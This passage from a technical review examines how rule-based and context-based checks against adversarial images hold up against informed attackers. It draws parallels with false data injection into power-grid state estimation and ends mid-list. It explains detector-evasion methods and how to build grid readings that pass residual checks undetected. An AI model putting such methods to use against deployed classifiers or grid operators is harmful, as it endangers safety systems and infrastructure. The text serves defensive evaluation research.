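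An informed attacker can run both attacks on each image and submit whichever result works, so 56.8% is too high an estimate for the network with a new final layer, and 60.7% may be too high for the fine-tuned one. Results from APGD-T, a version of APGD-CE that targets one wrong class at a time, also suggest that these estimates are too high. Without the check, APGD-T reduced the accuracy of the rule-trained, fine-tuned ANIMALS network to 18.0%. With the check, accuracy was 97.3%, because nearly all the images that fooled the network also broke the rules, which APGD-T does not take into account. Melacci and colleagues did not test an attack that combines APGD-T's search method with MKA's rule term, and such an attack could lower accuracy considerably more than either.

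How the rule-based defence compares with Neural Rejection, the detector that uses no rules, also depends on the attack. On the ANIMALS network with a new final layer, Neural Rejection scored 55.5% under MKA, close to the rule-based defence's 56.8%. Under APGD-CE, it scored 58.5%, almost 11 points more than the rule-based defence. On the fine-tuned network, the rule-based defence was clearly ahead under both attacks, as Neural Rejection scored only 37.3% under MKA and 38.3% under APGD-CE.

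### Attacks that follow a knowledge graph

*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) comes closer to isolating how much the rules help an attacker. All of its attackers have full access to the image recogniser, but only some use the rules.

The rules come from a knowledge graph, a network of labels joined by known relations. Mahmood and Elhamifar built theirs from WordNet, a database of English words, by linking each label to its more general parent, such as "car" to "vehicle". Adding these parent labels increased the number of labels from 20 to 35 for the PASCAL-VOC image collection and from 80 to 116 for NUS-WIDE. A prediction fails the check if a parent label is on while all its child labels are off, as when the recogniser reports a vehicle but no kind of vehicle.

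The attacker picks one label that the recogniser has reported, such as "bicycle", and tries to remove it. An informed attacker first works out the smallest set of other labels that must also be removed to satisfy the rules. That set includes "vehicle" unless the picture also contains a car. The table gives results for ML-GCN, a recogniser that learns relations between labels from data, at an L∞ budget of 0.004. "Detected" is the share of successful attacks that the check finds anywhere in the graph. "Undetected success" is the share of all attacked images on which the label changes and the check finds nothing.

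| What the attacker does with the other labels | PASCAL-VOC, detected | PASCAL-VOC, undetected success | NUS-WIDE, detected | NUS-WIDE, undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 71.9% | 28.1% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Holds them all fixed | 94.9% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Changes the related ones, ignores the rest | 45.0% | 55.0% | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| Changes the related ones, holds the rest fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.6% |

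Using the graph raises the rate of undetected success from at most 28.1% to 100% on PASCAL-VOC, and from at most 15.5% to 99.6% on NUS-WIDE. The attacker's budget and access to the model are the same in every row, so the difference comes from using the rules. On two other recognisers, the attacker who changed the related labels and held the rest fixed succeeded undetected on 93.3% to 99.1% of images.

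On PASCAL-VOC, the easiest attack to detect was the one that left the other labels alone, although an attacker might expect it to attract less attention. It removes "bicycle" but keeps "vehicle", which is the kind of inconsistency the check is designed to detect. An attacker who also changes the related labels may still be detected, because the alteration can disturb labels elsewhere in the picture. In one example, an attack on "boat" kept the labels related to "boat" consistent but switched off "person" and left "organism" on.

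With the larger set of labels on NUS-WIDE, attacks were less likely to stay consistent by accident, and the check detected 95.2% of those that ignored the other labels. It gave no protection against an attacker who satisfied the whole graph. That attacker did not need a larger perturbation budget, since at ε = 0.004 all four methods switched off the chosen label on at least 97% of images.

These results are much worse for the defender than the 60.7% on ANIMALS, probably in large part because of the rules. To hide a bicycle in a hierarchy, an attacker only has to switch off the labels above it that have no other support, whereas turning an albatross into an ostrich means changing several properties in different directions. The graph check also uses only whether each label is on or off, while φ rises for undecided scores as well. Finally, Melacci and colleagues' best result comes from a network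 they trained with the rules, while Mahmood and Elhamifar used their graph only for checking.

### Do the objects in a scene belong together?

A defender can also check whether the objects in a picture usually appear together. An object detector, which locates and names each object in an image, might report a boat beside a stop sign. That combination is possible but unusual. The check relies on regularities learned from photographs, not on rules that must hold, so it can flag a harmless but odd scene as an attack.

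Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, study a simple version. Their check accepts a list of objects only if every pair on the list has appeared together in some training image. Three objects can therefore pass even if no training image contained all three. In their example, a street scene has a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. An attacker who makes the detector label the crosswalk as a boat fails the check, because boats and stop signs never appear together in the training images. If the attacker also changes the stop sign's label to water, the list becomes person, boat and water, and it passes.

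Usually several consistent lists would achieve the attacker's goal. To choose one, he uses a table that estimates how often each label can be changed into each other label within the budget. He prepares this table in advance using his own models. He then submits a single image and never sees the system's answers.

Cai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows which objects tend to appear together but cannot see inside the model. The MKA tests did not include this case. They report that this attacker fooled the defended detector significantly more often than attackers who ignored context. On PASCAL-VOC, in the black-box setting, the attacker's single attempt did about as well as an attack that could observe the detector's output and adjust over three queries.

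The check he defeated was weak, however. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar co-occurrence check against attackers who ignored it. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random attacked region looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Against digital attacks that changed one object's label, the check scored 0.675 on PASCAL-VOC and 0.605 on COCO, which has busier scenes. Such a check has nothing to compare when a picture contains only one object, and PASCAL-VOC images contain 1.4 kinds of object on average.

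Li and colleagues' own defence, SCEME, uses more of the scene by relating each region of the image to other regions on the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the scene as a whole. It then trains an autoencoder for each class on that class's normal appearance and surroundings. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. If an attack makes a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign, the speed-limit autoencoder receives the surroundings of a junction and reconstructs them badly. SCEME flags a region as suspicious when its reconstruction error is large.

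SCEME scored 0.938 and 0.959 against the same digital attacks. In a separate test on 1,000 altered stop signs, it detected 54% at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions, while a version without the explicit relations between regions detected 33%. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean regions, the two versions detected 93% and 91%. These relations therefore helped most when the defender could tolerate very few false alarms.

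*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) uses a language model to check whether the detected objects fit together. This check works with most object detectors without retraining them and detects attacks about as well as the earlier context-aware method that depends on a particular detector.

The attackers in Li and colleagues' tests had full access to the object detector but did not try to satisfy SCEME. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that also tries to satisfy it. The attack first makes the detector give the wrong answer. It then works out which internal description of the surroundings the autoencoders would accept, and adjusts the image until the detector produces both the wrong answer and a description close to that one.

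The next table shows the share of attempts that both fooled the detector and passed SCEME, calculated from the rates that Yin and colleagues report for each. They set SCEME's threshold to flag 10% of clean images.

| Attacker's aim | PASCAL-VOC, ignores SCEME | PASCAL-VOC, adapts to SCEME | COCO, ignores SCEME | COCO, adapts to SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's label | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
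| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Make an absent object appear | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

Both attackers have full access to the detector, so the improvement comes from adapting to the check. Adapted attacks fooled the detector less often. On PASCAL-VOC, the success rate fell from 97.0% to 88.6% for attempts to change a label, and from 90.5% to 68.2% for attempts to make an absent object appear. But among the attacks that fooled the detector, the share that also passed SCEME rose from 19.9% to 90.5% for changed labels, and from 43.6% to 96.4% for absent objects.

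An attacker can evade SCEME without access to its weights. In a grey-box test, the attacker knew how the defence worked, trained a separate detector and autoencoders on similar images, and attacked those. Of the altered images that changed an object's label on the real detector, 92.3% passed SCEME's check, slightly more than with full access. Hiding objects became harder, but only because fewer attempts fooled the detector. Keeping a context check's parameters secret therefore protects little if the attacker knows its design and can collect similar photographs.

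The attack passes the check by making the detector report other objects nearby that fit the false label. To get a car labelled as a television, it also got part of the car park labelled as a table. To get another car labelled as a bicycle, it also made the detector report a person on top of it. The search found these extra objects without Yin and colleagues specifying them.

That search works better when the attacker can change the whole picture. When Yin and colleagues restricted the changes to the target object, the share of attempts that fooled the detector fell from 88.6% to 66.7% for attacks that changed an object's label, and from 68.2% to 34.5% for attacks that made the detector report an object that wasn't there. Most of the attempts that still fooled the detector also passed SCEME, as before. On COCO, attacks also tended to succeed less often in scenes with more objects, probably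 because more objects had to fit the false label.

Restricting the attacker to changing the object matters for physical attacks, because someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot repaint the junction around it. Even with this restriction, an attacker could change the object's label and get past SCEME in about 59% of attempts. Those attacks were digital, so they could set every pixel of the object exactly. A printed sticker seen from a moving car gives the attacker much less control.

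## How could an attacker find out rules that are kept secret?

The MKA attacker starts with the defender's full list of rules. Melacci and colleagues expect that attackers won't have this list in many practical settings, and they leave open how hard it would be to infer. An attacker could guess the rules from common knowledge, learn them from similar data, extract them from a trained network, or infer them from which inputs the system rejects.

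### Guessing the rules or learning them from data

An attacker can guess rules without access to the system, given an idea of which labels it uses. Much of what the black-box tests withheld from the attacker is public. The CIFAR-100 groups come with the dataset, most of the ANIMALS rules come from a published benchmark, and anyone can list the parts of a motorbike. Other rules are harder to guess because they hold only within one system. An attacker would not think of "a bird that is a good flier is an albatross" without knowing that the system covers seven species, only three of them birds.

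A partly correct guess may barely help the attacker, as when he raises "animal" together with "cat" in the motorbike example but leaves "vehicle" high. But he doesn't have to satisfy every rule, only to bring the total below the threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues did not test an attacker whose list of rules was less complete than the defender's.

An attacker who has similar, fully labelled images can look for the rules in the labels. If all 2,000 cat pictures are also labelled "animal", then "every cat is an animal" is an obvious candidate. The 33 labels of ANIMALS allow 33 × 32 = 1,056 rules of the form "every A is a B", and some false ones may hold in a small sample by chance. Following a false rule does not expose the attack, but it gives the attacker another label to control.

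The attacker could also succeed without learning the rules. To make the classifier label an albatross as an ostrich, he could take a correctly labelled photograph of a real ostrich and aim for its complete set of labels. Those labels satisfy every true rule, including rules the attacker has never thought of. This may mean changing more labels than the rules require, so it could need a larger perturbation budget. None of the attacks in Melacci and colleagues' results works this way.

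The best evidence that an attacker can work out secret rules by learning from similar data comes from checks that the defender also learned from data. Cai and colleagues' attacker needed only a record of which objects appear together in photographs, and Yin and colleagues' grey-box attacker trained a separate copy of the context check. Both attackers could repeat the defender's learning process. An attacker facing rules written by an expert has to infer them from their effects, which may be harder.

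### Reading the rules from the network or its rejections

Extracting rules from a network requires its weights, or at least the chance to run it on many inputs and read all its labels. Melacci and colleagues say they are developing special neural architectures to extract such rules, as part of research on making a model's decisions understandable. They aim to obtain rules where no expert has written any, but an attacker could use the same methods to recover a defender's rules.

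Training with the rules probably makes them easier to extract, because the network's outputs then follow them more closely. This training lowered the fine-tuned network's average φ on clean test images from 0.38 to 0.09 on ANIMALS and from 0.96 to 0.44 on CIFAR-100. But an attacker who infers rules from the outputs may pick up coincidences that the network has learned, and may miss rules that the defender uses only in the rejection check. If the system shows users the species but hides properties such as "good flier", they also can't read most of the relationships directly.

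Even when the system hides those labels, the attacker learns from each rejection that φ was above τ for that input, although not which rule was broken. To test a suspected rule, he could use a surrogate model to prepare images that should break only that rule, and see whether the system rejects them unusually often. One rejection is weak evidence, because the system also rejects about 10% of clean images. Three in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 attempts, if the rejections were independent.

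This attacker may not need to work out the rules either, because he can keep altering an image until the system accepts it and gives a wrong answer. Melacci and colleagues' black-box attacker did not use the target's rejections to improve his images, so the high accuracy in those tests is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who does. A defender can slow this attack by limiting the number of queries, or by sending suspect inputs to a human reviewer without telling the user.

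### A rule that is pure algebra

Researchers have studied in detail how an attacker could infer a hidden rule in power grids. A control centre collects readings from meters across the grid and uses them to estimate the grid's state, such as the voltage angle at each bus (a junction where power lines meet). There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings have to be consistent with one another, and a faulty meter usually makes them inconsistent.

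In the simplified linear model, the relationship is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the measurement noise. The matrix H has m rows and n columns and depends on how the lines connect the buses and on the lines' electrical properties. It represents the defender's domain knowledge. If all the meters are equally noisy, the best estimate of the state is

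x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The centre then computes the residual, r = z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimated state. If the length of r exceeds a threshold, the centre treats some of the readings as bad. The residual does the same job as φ, and engineers likewise set its threshold to keep false alarms rare.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can evade this check completely. He chooses any error c that he wants in the estimated state and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

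(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

As an invented example, a grid has two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, and three meters. The first meter measures x₁, the second measures x₂, and the third measures x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and without noise the third reading equals the first minus the second. Suppose the true state is (5, 2) and the first meter reads 0.3 too high.

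| Case | Readings | Estimated state | Length of residual | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3, 2.0, 3.0 | 5.2, 2.1 | 0.17 | accept |
| Add 3 to the first reading | 8.3, 2.0, 3.0 | 7.2, 3.1 | 1.91 | alarm |
| Add 3 to the first and third readings | 8.3, 2.0, 6.0 | 8.2, 2.1 | 0.17 | accept |

The last row uses c = (3, 0), which gives Hc = (3, 0, 3). As with the false cat, the attacker escapes detection by changing everything that has to change together. His task is easier than the MKA attacker's because he alters the readings directly and can satisfy the rule exactly. The MKA attacker alters a photograph and can influence the labels only through the network.

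Knowing H also helps an attacker get past defences that operators add to the residual check. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LESSON*, attack a neural network that tries to locate false readings in the grid. Their attacker searches for an error in the state instead of altering each reading separately. Every candidate then passes the residual check, so the search only has to fool the network. In simulations on a standard 118-bus test grid, all four versions of the attack succeeded every time. On grids with 14 and 30 buses, the hardest version still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

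### Learning the grid's rule from its readings

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that attackers generally cannot get the grid's configuration easily, but later research showed that they may not need it. An undetectable change only has to be a combination of the columns of H, so an attacker who knows the set of all such combinations, called the column space, does not need the individual entries of H.

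In the three-meter example, readings without noise always lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who records (5, 2, 3) and later (4, 1, 3) can subtract the second from the first to get (1, 1, 0). Adding this difference to any later readings leaves the residual unchanged, so the attacker has found an undetectable change without knowing what any of the meters measure.

Real readings contain noise, so the attacker needs many of them. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014), in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, use the way the readings vary over time. Their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of readings varies together, is

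Σ_z = HΣ_xHᵀ + σ²I

where Σ_x describes the variation in the grid's state and σ² is the variance of the noise. Changes in the state move the readings only within the column space, while noise moves them equally in every direction. The n directions in which the readings vary most therefore span the column space. The attacker estimates these directions from recorded readings and combines them into a change that affects only the meters he controls.

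Kim and colleagues designed this attack for the linear model but simulated it with the more realistic nonlinear equations, on grids with 14 and 118 buses. With 1,000 recorded observations, the attacker distorted the estimated state about as much as one who knew H. On the larger grid, he needed to observe only about 2% of the sensors to attack around a single bus. He could use partial information about the grid's layout to choose those sensors, so this version still required some inside knowledge.

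Lakshminarayana, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids*, examined how long an attacker would have to eavesdrop on the sensors. The paper's 118-bus grid produces 490 readings at a time. Collecting ten times as many observations as sensors, at one useful observation a minute, would take 4,900 minutes, or about 80 hours. Operators may have changed the grid's connections by then, which would make the older readings misleading.

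With fewer observations, some of the estimated directions are mostly noise, and an attack that uses them is likely to raise the alarm. Lakshminarayana and colleagues use a result from random matrix theory, which describes large matrices with random entries. It implies that the attacker can reliably recover a direction only if the variance that the grid's state adds along it, relative to the noise, exceeds √p, where p is the number of sensors divided by the number of observations. The attacker can estimate from his own data how many directions meet this condition, and ignore the rest.

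On the 14-bus grid, which has 13 unknown angles and 54 sensors, the attacker could recover 7 directions from 108 observations (twice the number of sensors) and 12 from 10,800 (200 times the number). The attack that was hardest to detect used only the best-estimated direction. With 108 observations, it doubled the error in the estimated state under the nonlinear equations, and the check detected it only 20% of the time. At one observation a minute, collecting that many takes less than two hours of listening. On the 118-bus grid, the same ratio of observations to sensors would take about 16 hours.

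Using only one direction gives the attacker less freedom to choose which meters to alter. Lakshminarayana and colleagues found that an attacker with few observations can alter fewer meters only by accepting a higher risk of detection. They assume the attacker can read every sensor in the grid, which requires only listening to network traffic, but may be able to alter only some of them, which is harder.

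These results depend on how noisy the sensors are and how much the grid's state varies, because more variation relative to the noise makes the column space easier to learn. The check is also linear, so the attacker only has to find a flat surface. Rules about animals have no such simple shape, and an attacker who sees only the species could not learn from the hidden property scores. The grid studies show that secrecy can fail quickly when the attacker can observe the quantities that the rule connects, but they do not show how quickly it would fail for an image classifier.

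### Protecting sensors instead of the rule

A grid operator can also stop undetectable attacks by securing some of the meters, even if the attacker knows H. Suppose he cannot alter the readings from a set P of protected sensors, and let H_P be the rows of H for those sensors. His change must then satisfy

H_P c = 0

If the protected sensors are enough to determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, which means no attack. Kim and colleagues cite the general result that an undetectable attack is possible exactly when the sensors outside the attacker's control are not enough to determine the state.

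In the three-meter example, protecting the first reading forces c₁ to be zero, but the attacker can still add (0, 3, −3) to the readings. Protecting the first two forces both c₁ and c₂ to be zero, and any change to the third reading then leaves a residual. In general, the operator needs to protect the right sensors, and at least as many of them as there are unknowns. This guarantee rules out only changes that leave the residual exactly as it was, so small changes can still be lost in the noise.

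Kim and colleagues also describe an attack that works when the attacker controls too few sensors to make an undetectable change. Control centres commonly respond to an alarm by removing the reading that fits worst and estimating the state again. In a "data framing" attack, the attacker deliberately sets off the alarm with a change that makes uncompromised sensors look faulty. Once the centre has discarded those sensors' readings, the remaining false readings appear consistent. On the 14-bus grid, the attacker controlled seven sensors and framed seven others, whereas the undetectable attack required control of all 14. An operator who relies on protected sensors should therefore make sure that the removal step never discards their readings.

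Image classifiers have no direct equivalent of a protected meter, because an attacker who can change any pixel can affect every label the network computes from the image. The closest equivalent would be evidence from outside the image, such as a map showing whether a junction has a stop sign, provided the attacker cannot alter the map too.

### Is it worth keeping the rules secret?

Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to defences against adversarial examples, and the case for this is strong when the secret is a list of facts. An employee can leak the list, a thief can copy it along with the model, and an outsider can guess or learn much of it. The defender may not notice, so he cannot tell whether the protection he measured against an uninformed attacker still exists. Protecting enough sensors satisfies the principle because it works even if the operator publishes H.

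Keeping rules secret can still be useful, even if it isn't the whole defence. An attacker who needs 80 hours of readings may be discovered while he collects them, and one who has to test rules by trial and error may run out of queries. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender can benefit from these obstacles but shouldn't depend on them. An attacker who needs a larger perturbation budget needs it for every input, but he has to work out the rules only once. He can then reuse them in every later attack and share them with others.

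The value of secrecy therefore depends on whether the defender can change the secret faster than attackers can learn it. Power grids are unusual because their operators can change the physical system behind the rules. In a "moving target defence", they alter the electrical properties of some lines, which changes H and makes the attacker's recorded readings out of date. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest deciding how often to make these changes by estimating how quickly attackers learn. A defender with rules about animals can change which true rules to check, but an attacker who aims for all the labels of a real ostrich would satisfy the new selection too.

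Measuring the value of secrecy for a rule-based classifier would require tests in which only the attacker's knowledge of the rules changes, and not his access to the model as well. A suitable experiment would keep the model, the attacker's access to it, the search method and the perturbation budget the same, and give the attacker one of four lists:

- no rules;
- rules guessed by people who know only the names of the labels;
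- rules learned from a separate collection of labelled images;
- the defender's actual rules.

The researchers would compare how often each attacker gets a wrong answer past the check. Suppose the rates were 10% with no rules, 40% with guessed rules and 50% with the actual rules. Guessing would then have given the attacker three-quarters of the benefit of a leak, (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), so secrecy would prevent only the remaining quarter. The researchers should also record the time, data and queries needed to produce each list, because secrecy forces the attacker to spend them. Repeating the experiment with full access to the network's weights, and again with only a surrogate model, would show whether knowing the rules helps an attacker more with or without that access.

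Mahmood and Elhamifar tested two extremes, attacks that use no rules and attacks that use the actual rules, which in this case were a label hierarchy. Both assume full access to the model. Attacks that used the hierarchy succeeded undetected far more often, so keeping it secret would have helped the defence a great deal if attackers could not have guessed it. But the hierarchy came from WordNet, which anyone can download.

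## How can a test overstate what the rules add?

On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned network that uses rules in both training and rejection scores 56.7% on clean images and 67.0% under Square, one of the AutoAttack attacks. As on ANIMALS, the score rises because Melacci and colleagues penalise rejections only on clean images, not because the network recognises attacked images better.

### What the 67.0% consists of

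Square needs no access to a network's weights. It tries random changes to an image and uses the network's scores to decide which to keep. Without the check, this network's accuracy was 60.0% on clean images and 60.1% under Square, so the attack had almost no effect. The predictions were therefore nearly the same in both tests, and comparing the test results with and without the check shows roughly how the check divided those predictions.

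| Network's label | Check | Share of images | Counts as, if clean | Counts as, if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | accepts | 56.7% | correct | correct |
| Right | rejects | 3.3% | error | correct |
| Wrong | rejects | 6.9% | error | correct |
| Wrong | accepts | 33.0% | error | error |

The check rejected about 10% of all the images, the same share of ordinary validation images that Melacci and colleagues allowed it to reject. It apparently rejected Square's images no more often than clean ones, and the ten-point rise comes from the scoring alone. The same calculation for Square images prepared on a surrogate gives rejection rates between 8.7% and 10.4% for all five networks tested on CIFAR-100.

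The check was still useful here, because it rejected about 17% of the wrong answers and only 5.5% of the right ones. But the network would have made most of these mistakes without any attack.

A system that rejected every image would score 0% on clean images and 100% under every attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a definition that prevents this. The system succeeds on an image only if it meets two conditions:

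- it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly;
- it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget ε.

This combined score cannot exceed the accuracy on clean images, so for the CIFAR-100 network it is at most 56.7%. For the fully defended ANIMALS network under MKA, the attack that uses the rules, the combined score is between 53.9% and 60.7%. The upper limit is the published score under attack. The lower limit assumes that the 6.8% of images that fail when clean do not overlap with the 39.3% that fail under attack. The scoring matters much less for this network because most of the failures come from the attack.

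Researchers should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and rejections separately for clean and attacked images, alongside the combined score. The most important figure for security is the share of attacked images on which the system accepts a wrong answer. Mahmood and Elhamifar's "undetected success" is close to this measure.

### One network, five attacks

The next table shows how the choice of attack affects accuracy on ANIMALS, in per cent. The network was trained with the rules, and only its final layer is new. Every attack ran directly on this network at ε = 0.5.

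| Attack | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| FAB-T | 21.5 | 100.0 |
| APGD-T | 15.4 | 97.7 |
| MKA | 25.0 | 56.8 |
| APGD-CE | 19.0 | 47.8 |

Testing only with APGD-T would make the check appear to stop nearly every attack, even though more than half of APGD-CE attacks succeed. Without the check, APGD-T is the more damaging of the two, so an attack's strength against the undefended network does not show how well it will do against the defended one.

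Square's 100.0% is almost no evidence that the check works, because the attack barely harmed the network without it. FAB-T fooled the network, but its images lie close to class boundaries, where φ tends to be high. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes this as a common problem in tests of detectors. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are unusually close to a boundary or that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, and a detector can learn to recognise either trait. An attacker who knows this can aim for images with an ordinary distance from the boundary and ordinary confidence.

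Averaging the five results with the check gives 80.5%, but a real attacker would not choose an attack at random. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. The published totals do not show which images each attack fooled, so the share of safe images could be anywhere from 2.3%, if no two attacks fooled the same image, to 47.8%, if MKA and APGD-T fooled only images that APGD-CE also fooled.

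### What happened to earlier detectors

In 2017, few researchers tested their defences against attackers who knew about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Five added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Like the rule check, each detector relied on a property that was supposed to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, though none used rules about labels.

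One of these detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, had an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete system, they succeeded every time, and on average they had to change the image only 10% more (an L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

They also found that the obvious way of adapting an attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An attack that has to fool both a classifier and a detector must balance the two aims, and no fixed weight can do this if one of them varies over several orders of magnitude during the search. They therefore attacked a second detector, by Gong and colleagues, by combining it with the classifier into a single function that changed at a fairly steady rate. An ordinary attack on this function also succeeded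 every time.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, but *On Adaptive Attacks* circumvented all thirteen it examined, using only known techniques. One of these defences was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network, so tiny changes to the image make the scores jump. Its inventors, Xiao and colleagues, reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial examples. The new attack averaged the network's response over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The original tests used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and restarts alone can often lower accuracy by ten points or more.

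### Could MKA be stronger?

MKA has some of the same weaknesses. It takes 50 steps, and unlike APGD-CE it does not restart. It also minimises a total that does not always indicate whether an attack succeeds. On ANIMALS, Melacci and colleagues set the weight of the rules, α, to 0.1, and the label part of the total can fall no lower than −4. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.5 and the search finds two images with the wrong label:

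- The first has a label part of −4 and φ = 1, for a total of −3.9. The system rejects it.
- The second has a label part of −3 and φ = 0.1, for a total of −2.99. The system accepts it.

MKA's objective is lower for the first image, although only the second defeats the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks* calls such an objective inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its lowest value can miss an attack that works. A better objective would count φ only where it exceeds τ, and could also use a different α for each image. Melacci and colleagues chose the α that gave the lowest total, but φ is never negative, so a smaller α can lower the total without making the attack better.

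The rule term may also have little effect when the network is confident. MKA's label part uses raw scores, but φ uses the scores after the network has converted them to values between 0 and 1. A converted score s changes with the raw score at a rate of s(1 − s), which is 0.09 when "animal" is at 0.1 but only about 0.001 when it is at 0.001. So if the network is almost certain that a picture shows no animal, the cat rule barely pushes the search towards raising the "animal" score. The published results don't show how much these weaknesses matter, but they all make the defence look better.

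*On Adaptive Attacks* also describes an attack that avoids choosing α at all. It takes a real image of another class, x_t, and alters the original until the network gives it the same raw scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of raw scores. The paper used this against a detector by Roth and colleagues, which checks how much the scores change when it adds noise to an image. They had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The score-copying attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of its images, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise. After the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none.

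An attacker could use this method against the rule check by aiming for all the labels of a real ostrich. If the system accepts the ostrich photograph, it would also accept an altered image with exactly the same scores, because φ would be the same. An image with approximately the same scores might also pass. The attack may work less well on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, whose scores are harder to copy.

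Testing a defence with attacks built on a surrogate model can also make it look too strong. *On Adaptive Attacks* warns that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy or less under attack. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target may still respond differently to changes in the input.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

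Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2 without more training data. The difference in difficulty between detecting an attack and labelling the attacked input correctly is therefore smaller than it seems.

The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and follows these steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
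2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to ε in the original image x, whose true label is "albatross", and the attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it "albatross", because x̂ is within ε of x.

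If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, x′, but that image cannot be far from x:

D(x, x′) ≤ D(x, x̂) + D(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′ and is robust at every point within ε of x, so it must also label x′ "albatross". The new classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector is robust, and it doesn't have to identify which image was the original.

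The classifier is fully specified but too slow to use, because it has to search every image within ε/2. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a practical way to do that search for a neural network.

The proof also works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on clean images may be as low as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

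### What the proof says about large gains

If a detector is highly robust to perturbations up to a given distance, then a highly robust classifier must exist at half that distance. Tramèr compared the results claimed for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers, and 12 of the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. For example, Miller and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. That would mean a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%.

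These claims could all be true, since the classifiers they imply are slow and nobody has built them. Tramèr doubts that they all are, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data, not computing power, and because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

The same reasoning applies to the rule check. On the ANIMALS network with only a new final layer, the check stopped every FAB-T attack at ε = 0.5, and accuracy on clean images was 92.3%. If no attack could do better than FAB-T, this would imply a classifier with 92.3% accuracy against every attack at ε = 0.25. But the APGD-CE result shows that a stronger attack exists. MKA's result for the fully defended fine-tuned network implies a classifier with at least 53.9% accuracy at ε = 0.25. To judge whether that is plausible, researchers would need to know how well the best robust classifiers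 do on ANIMALS at that distance.

Detection may still have a real benefit, because the proof allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Results for certified defences are close to this. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255.

Rules may also supply information that the training images lack, which makes a large gain somewhat less surprising. But that information should help even a classifier that cannot reject images. On the fine-tuned ANIMALS network, training with the rules raised accuracy under the most damaging attack, APGD-T, only from 12.9% to 18.0%.

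The proof concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector can still catch nearly all attacks by people who don't know it is there. The proof also requires a true distance, meaning that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions and never more than the total distance through a third input. The size of a sticker on a road sign, as researchers usually measure it, doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do the changes available to a malware author who can add content but not remove it.

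### A test protocol

These results suggest five requirements for a test of a rule-based defence:

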